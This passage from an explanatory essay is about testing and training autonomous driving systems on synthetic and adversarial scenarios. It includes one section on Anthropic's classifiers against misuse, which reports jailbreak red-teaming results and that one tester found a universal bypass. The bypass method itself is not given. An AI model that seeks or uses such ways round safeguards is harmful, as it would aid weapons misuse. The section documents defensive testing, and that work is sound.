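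The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The two articles do not bind carmakers directly, but the European Commission must take their requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles.

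### Can a list be complete?

The strongest argument against relying on a list is that nobody can show it is complete. Analysts list the situations they can imagine, and a fatal one may not be among them. The world also changes after they finish. Abrecht and colleagues cite electric scooters, a new kind of road user that nobody foresaw. Many data sets do not contain them, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian, although a scooter moves much faster.

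Engineers can try to estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams make lists separately. Suppose one team names 60 hazards, the other names 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found 40 of the first team's 60, or two-thirds. If its 50 hazards are also two-thirds of all hazards, there are 75 in total. The two lists together contain 70, which leaves about 5 that neither team named.

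This calculation assumes that the teams find hazards independently. Two groups of engineers with the same training tend to think of the same hazards and overlook the same ones, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimate overstates how complete they are. Including a firefighter, a bus driver and a wheelchair user would probably reduce the problem, but no calculation can reveal a hazard that no team member could imagine.

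An incomplete list still removes hazards. In Koopman's example of the car with 100,000 rare types of surprise, a billion miles of testing increased the distance between surprises by only about 1 percent. If engineers listed and fixed a tenth of the surprises, the distance would increase by about 11 percent before anyone had met one of them on the road. Listing a tenth may be achievable, because one entry can describe a whole class. For example, "deep water on the road" includes underpasses, car parks and fords, while a recording shows one flood in one place.

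Listing foreseeable situations is a good approach, but it depends on engineers fixing what they list. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had by then barred the company from its freeways (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Neither situation was hard to foresee, and Waymo knew about a closely related hazard six months earlier, when it paused its freeway service because of construction sites.

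## Making training data for situations not yet observed

Some foreseeable situations are too dangerous or too rare to record on purpose. Engineers can make synthetic examples of them by using a simulator, altering recordings or using a generative model. Programs that learn to drive by copying people especially need these examples, because good drivers rarely get into dangerous situations.

### How small errors build up

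In imitation learning, a program trains on records of what an expert did in different situations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning with the expert's action as the label. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the records contain almost no examples of a car that has drifted half a metre and is pointing at the kerb.

A program trained on these records will sometimes steer slightly wrong. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that even a small error can take the program into a state the expert never visited. The program makes larger errors there, which lead it into even less familiar states.

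Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a bound on the damage in 2010. Suppose a task has $T$ decisions and the program gets each one wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ as long as it stays in situations like the expert's. In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance of a mistake by decision $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, so the expected number of wrong decisions is at most

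$$\varepsilon+2\varepsilon+\dots+T\varepsilon\approx\frac{T^2\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Ross and Bagnell's bound, $T^2\varepsilon$, also grows as the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this growth to the program's inability to recover after a mistake.

A program that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a one-minute drive. If it gets 1 in 10,000 wrong and recovers at once, it averages 0.06 wrong decisions per drive. If each mistake makes all later decisions in the drive wrong, the average can reach about 18. In a ten-minute drive, the average with recovery rises tenfold to 0.6, while the average without recovery rises a hundredfold to about 1,800 out of 6,000.

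Real programs correct many of their small mistakes, so they usually do better than this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work showing that changing the loss function can remove the penalty for longer tasks when states and actions are discrete. For continuous control, such as steering, it cites a proof that changing the learning procedure can't rule out errors that grow exponentially, which is a reason to change the data instead.

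Recoveries can also be recorded from real driving. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists two ways to do it. Engineers can add noise to the controls while the expert drives, so that the expert has to correct it, or they can let the program act and ask the expert what it should have done, a method called DAgger. Both work well for a robot arm in a laboratory. On a public road, the first would mean pushing a real car off course, and the second would mean handing the car to a program that is known to drift.

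### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), researchers at Waymo, tried inventing the missing recoveries. They started with about 60 days of continuous expert driving, which gave them 26 or 30 million training examples (the paper contains both figures). Their network received a simplified view from above, 80 metres square, that showed the road, traffic lights and intended route, with other road users as boxes. It predicted the car's path for the next two seconds. Because the input was a simple drawing, the researchers could invent a situation by moving a box, without having to edit a camera image.

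When trained only to imitate the expert, the program could get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, even though there was room to pass. If its input included its own recent movements, it might also learn to stop at a stop sign only when those movements showed that the expert had already begun to slow down. When the program was driving, there was no expert to begin slowing down, so it would never stop. The researchers therefore hid the past movements in half of the training examples.

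To create examples of recovery, the researchers took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original endpoint. Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or left the road. They kept these because the real data contained no collisions. They gave altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the program wouldn't learn to swerve.

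A program trained only to imitate would imitate the invented collisions too. Bansal and colleagues therefore added losses that penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects or the area off the road. They also switched off the imitation losses in a random half of the examples, leaving only the added losses. The table shows the results in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation.

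| Training | Collided with the parked car | Recovered after starting off course |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half | None |
| With invented disturbances | About half | Half |
| With disturbances and added losses | About half | Half |
| With both, and imitation switched off in half of the examples | 10% | All |

The synthetic disturbances taught the program to recover from a moderate drift, but they didn't help with the parked car until the added losses had enough influence. The synthetic examples therefore depended on engineers who could state what was bad about them.

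Behind a slow car, the full version did worse than a version that simply gave imitation less weight. It twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. The full version also drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues give no failure counts for those runs and say that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

Relying only on observed data is also a problem in testing. On 10,000 held-back examples of expert driving, the imitation-only program predicted the expert's path more accurately than the full version, even though it drove far worse. Those examples contained only situations that the expert's driving had produced. When the program controls the car, its actions lead to different situations, so engineers have to let it drive, at least in simulation, to find out how it handles them.

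### Physical simulation and altered recordings

In a physical simulation, engineers build a scene from shapes, materials and laws of motion, and software computes what each sensor would record. To simulate the flooded underpass, they choose the water depth, light, rain and traffic. Nobody has to label the result, because the engineers entered the depth themselves. At one scene per second, the software could simulate all 65,536 combinations of conditions in about 18 hours, while a team would need more than 11 years to stage them.

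The weakness, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, is that nobody can specify every detail of a scene, so the braking system may train on water that is too clean and flat.

Altering a recording keeps more of the real scene. In a lidar recording, engineers can delete the laser points that came from a particular vehicle, fill in the background it had hidden, put the vehicle somewhere else, and delete the points it would hide there. The rest of the scene is still measured data. Engineers could similarly add water to a recording of a dry underpass, keeping the real walls, lighting and traffic and guessing only at the water.

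### Searching for scenes that cause failures

A hazard analysis can identify vehicles cutting in as a situation to simulate, but most of the versions engineers try will be easy for a good system. Engineers can use an automatic search to look for the versions that the current system gets wrong.

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, created new situations by altering recorded traffic. They took 5,000 driving logs from North American cities and chose the six seconds from each in which the car had the most potential conflicts with others. AdvSim changes a nearby vehicle's acceleration and steering within physical limits, updates the lidar data to match, and runs the complete driving system on the result. It then scores how bad the planned path was, for example whether it led to a collision, and uses the score to choose the next change. The most efficient search method they compared needed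 only 75 trials per scene.

This approach needs a correct label for every altered scene. Wang and colleagues allowed only changes that did not make the other vehicle collide with the human driver's original path, so they could still use that path as the label.

For the planning system P3, collisions within five seconds rose from 8.5 percent of scenes to 32.0 percent, an increase of 276 percent. (Dietterich's slides give 376 percent, which is the new rate as a percentage of the old one.) The researchers then retrained two versions of P3, one with extra training on difficult real scenes and the other on the original data plus altered scenes.

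| Training | Collisions in original scenes | Collisions in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| With difficult real scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| With altered scenes | 7.3% | 17.7% |

Real recordings alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement on altered scenes, which is good evidence for searching the logs first. Training on altered scenes brought a further gain. The two methods were practically equal on the original scenes, where the difference of 0.3 percentage points is about one scene out of 409.

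All of these tests took place in simulation. They were harsher than real driving in one respect, because the system couldn't revise its single five-second plan, whereas a real car plans again many times a second. The results therefore show that the search finds weaknesses and that training reduces them, but they don't give a crash rate for real roads.

The weaknesses are also partly specific to each system. Scenes that AdvSim made to defeat another planner, PLT, caused P3 to collide in 13.1 percent of cases, compared with 32.0 percent for scenes made to defeat P3 itself. Retraining produces a somewhat different system, so engineers have to search for weaknesses again. Dietterich lists the benefit of further rounds of searching and retraining as an open question.

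Dietterich also proposes a search that looks between training examples. Take two neighbouring examples $x_1$ and $x_2$, mix them in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and find the mixture where the network's output $f$ departs furthest from a straight line between its outputs for the two:

$$\max_{\alpha}\left|f(\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2)-\big[\alpha f(x_1)+(1-\alpha)f(x_2)\big]\right|$$

Engineers then create that case, obtain the right answer, retrain the network and repeat. They have to mix quantities such as speed and position rather than photographs, because a blend of two photographs does not show a possible scene. The method catches a network whose outputs swing wildly between its training examples, but it can miss one whose outputs change smoothly and are wrong. For example, a network that drew a straight line across the gap in the earlier sine curve would pass the check despite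 being badly wrong.

### Generative world models

A world model is a generative model that produces a scene and continues it as the car moves. Waymo (2026) describes its Waymo World Model, which is built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it with written descriptions, a layout of the road and other road users, or the simulated car's own driving.

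Waymo says its world model lets it explore situations that its fleet has never directly observed, such as a tornado, an elephant, a street on fire and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. It also says that simulations rebuilt purely from recordings break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded the scene from there. The world model fills in the missing views. It can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's own sensors would have detected.

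World models make the distinction between observed and synthetic data less clear, because they learn what a flood looks like from videos of real floods. Someone who prefers observed data could therefore defend them in the same way as broad pretraining. The lidar data are harder to defend this way. Ordinary videos contain no laser measurements, so the model has to predict what lidar would return from water that appeared in its training data only as images. Still water can reflect a laser beam away from the sensor, and a convincing picture of a flood is not evidence that the model predicts this correctly.

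Waymo's post gives demonstrations but doesn't measure whether the world model made its cars safer. The company could simulate a flooded street by February, and in April one of its cars slowed for real flood water and then drove on. This shows that a company can simulate a situation without its cars being able to handle it. It is only weak evidence against the method, because Waymo has not said whether that car's software was trained on simulated floods.

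### Synthetic requests for a language model

Language models provide a better-measured example. Companies want their models to refuse requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and they can't wait to collect many examples of successful misuse before training a safeguard. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard trained largely on invented requests.

Anthropic's researchers began by listing what the model may and may not help with. For example, it may give a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas. They used the company's model Claude to write many requests and answers for each category, then varied their language and style. They trained two classifiers on this material, one to check users' requests and the other to check the model's answers. To limit wrongful refusals, they also trained the classifiers on harmless requests from a contractor.

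The researchers tested the system with 10,000 synthetic attempts to get around the model's safety training. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The system needed 23.7 percent more computing power with the classifiers.

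The human tests are more informative than the 10,000 test attempts, which were also synthetic. In more than 3,000 hours of trying, 183 people failed to find a universal method, one that worked on every forbidden question, against an earlier prototype. But that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a week-long public trial of the improved version, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight test questions, and one of the four used a method that Anthropic judged universal.

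Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports on a successor that wrongly refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests in a month of real traffic. That is 500 wrongful refusals per million harmless requests, compared with about 3,800 extra ones at the earlier rate. The new system added only about 1 percent to the computation required. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness but no universal method of bypassing it.

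These gains can't all be credited to synthetic data. The successor also judges each answer together with the request that led to it. It runs a first check that takes little compute on all traffic, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second check that takes more. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the system, the final design uses a fortieth of the compute of a simpler version that examines every exchange in full.

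Synthetic requests also have an advantage over synthetic driving data, because real requests are text too and there is no camera or laser to imitate. They can still differ from what people will write, and Anthropic recommends using other defences alongside the classifiers because attackers may develop new methods.

### Recovering the real risk

Once engineers have filled a simulation with rare dangers, its failure rate no longer matches the failure rate in use. They can correct for this if they know how probable each situation is in reality. Let $P(s)$ be the real probability of situation $s$ and $Q(s)$ its probability in the simulation. Each failure then counts with weight $P(s)/Q(s)$, and the estimated risk from $n$ simulated scenes is

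$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(s_i)}{Q(s_i)}\,\text{fail}(s_i),$$

where $\text{fail}(s_i)$ is 1 if the system fails in scene $i$ and 0 otherwise. This is the same importance weighting that engineers use to adapt old records to a new region.

Suppose floods have a real probability of 0.000001 per decision, but the makers of the braking system give them 5 percent of 10,000 simulated scenes. The system fails in 200 of these 500 floods. Each failure has a weight of 0.000001/0.05, or 0.00002, so the estimated risk from floods is

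$$\frac{200\times0.00002}{10{,}000}=0.0000004.$$

A fleet that makes 10 million decisions a day would have about four failures a day caused by floods. Without the weights, the engineers would have concluded that floods cause a failure in 2 percent of all decisions, which is 50,000 times too high. If they had simulated floods only as often as they really occur, they would have needed about 500 million scenes to see 200 failures.

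In simulation, the failure rate in floods is 40 percent, plus or minus about 4 points, but the real probability of a flood is much less certain. If floods are three times as common as the engineers thought, the risk is three times as high, and more simulation will not reveal this. The engineers need rainfall records, road reports or driving logs to estimate how often floods happen, so observed data remain essential even when the training examples are synthetic.

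The mix of simulated floods also affects the estimate. Suppose 350 of the simulated floods were deep, with 190 failures, and 150 were shallow, with 10 failures, but only a tenth of real floods are deep. The failure rate in real floods is then about 11 percent instead of 40 percent, and the estimated risk falls to about 0.00000011. Engineers therefore need separate weights for deep and shallow water, and for any other difference that affects failures. The estimate leaves out the risk from any situation they never simulate, including unforeseen cases.

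### The runway detector

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of weighting to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. The researchers were at Stanford University and Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. They generated images with the flight simulator X-Plane and counted a failure whenever the network did not detect the runway.

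They varied the angle of descent from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. For the real probabilities, they assumed that descent angles cluster around 3 degrees and that the aircraft needs a detection more often as it gets closer.

Running the simulator for every possible approach would take too long, so the method fits a statistical model that predicts where the network will fail and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In each round, it chooses three new approaches to simulate. One is where the prediction is uncertain, one is near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one is inside a region of predicted failure. The first two choices also favour approaches that are likely in real flight, but less strongly as the search goes on. After each round, the method updates its predictions.

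After 333 rounds, the researchers had simulated 999 approaches and found 571 failures. They then divided the range of angles and distances into a grid of 250,000 points and added up the assumed real-world probabilities of the points where the statistical model predicted failure. This gave an estimated failure probability of 0.0058, or about one missed runway in 170 images. Random sampling from the assumed probabilities would have produced about 6 failures in 999 approaches. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's estimates were within 1 percent of the true values.

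The figure of 0.0058 applies only to the simulated conditions, and the simulations did not vary weather, time of day or airport. The researchers stress that the result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities, which they would prefer to learn from flight records. They also consider the simulator's accuracy an open problem, and suggest flying some of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the network's results in flight with those in simulation. At the time, the company was using the method to supplement, not replace, the usual certification work with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

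### What can go wrong with invented examples

The strongest argument for training only on observed data is that simulators contain errors. Suppose the makers of the braking system add 5,000 simulated floods to their million real recordings. Because only the simulated images show floods, the network can identify them all by the simulator's slightly too smooth surfaces, much as the pneumothorax model recognised chest drains. If it relies on this cue, it will miss a real flood and the car will drive in. Engineers can remove the cue by using the same simulator to make dry roads, wet roads and shallow puddles, so that the style of an image no longer predicts the answer, but they can't do this for errors they haven't noticed.

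A generated situation may also have no known correct response. A world model can produce an elephant on the road, but it doesn't determine whether the car should stop, reverse or creep past. AdvSim avoided this problem by keeping a human's path valid, and ChauffeurNet by penalising collisions without specifying the right action. Neither solution covers a tornado, where stopping and driving on could both be fatal. If experts can't agree on a response, a training label records only one person's guess. Engineers can still use such scenes to test for behaviour that every expert would consider wrong, such as accelerating towards the elephant.

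Training on rare dangers can also make a system too cautious. In the flood example, the fleet makes about ten flood decisions a day and gets four wrong. Suppose retraining reduces this to one, but the system now brakes needlessly in 1 of every 1,000 decisions on ordinary wet roads. If the fleet makes 100,000 such decisions a day, retraining prevents three failures a day but causes 100 needless stops. The change is worthwhile only if driving into a flood is more than about 33 times as bad as a needless stop, which is probably true on a quiet road but may not be on a busy one.

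The experiments are only partly reassuring about this. Retraining with AdvSim reduced collisions in both the original and altered scenes, although sideways acceleration rose by about 6 percent. Wang and colleagues did not count needless stops, but Anthropic counted wrongful refusals and reduced them while still using synthetic training data.

### Checks against reality

The most direct check on a simulator is to repeat some of its scenes in the real world. Engineers could flood a section of a test track to several depths, drive an empty car towards the water, and compare each run with a simulation of it. Suppose the outcomes agree in 36 of 40 runs. In three of the other four, the system passes in simulation but fails on the track, and in one it does the opposite. The real failure rate is then about 5 percentage points higher than the simulated one, so the estimated failure rate in floods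 rises from 40 to 45 percent.

Combining the two sources is also more precise than using the track alone, where 40 tests would leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The 40 matched pairs and the 500 simulated floods together reduce it to about 11, provided the pairs are a fair sample of the simulated scenes. The margin shrinks as the simulator gets closer to reality. If the simulator is poor, its results will often differ from the track results.

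Even after a successful match, engineers have to test whether training on the simulated scenes helps. They need to train one version with the synthetic data and one without, then test both on real flood recordings that neither has used. If they have only a few such recordings, it is usually better to keep them for testing than to train on them. If a version handles 30 independent real floods without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 10 percent. This is a weak guarantee, but it doesn't depend on the simulator.

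Needless braking is easier to measure because ordinary recordings are plentiful. Engineers can run both versions on a million unaltered recordings and compare how often each brakes where the human driver safely kept going. ChauffeurNet's misleading score on recorded driving is a reason to add tests in which the system's actions change what happens next.

Engineers can also run new software in the fleet's cars without letting it control the cars, and record what it would have done. In the flood example, the simulation predicts about 100 flood decisions in ten days, 40 of them wrong. If the logs show 300 flood decisions, 120 of them wrong, the simulator had the right failure rate but the engineers underestimated how common floods are. If the logs show 100 flood decisions, 80 of them wrong, the simulated floods were too easy.
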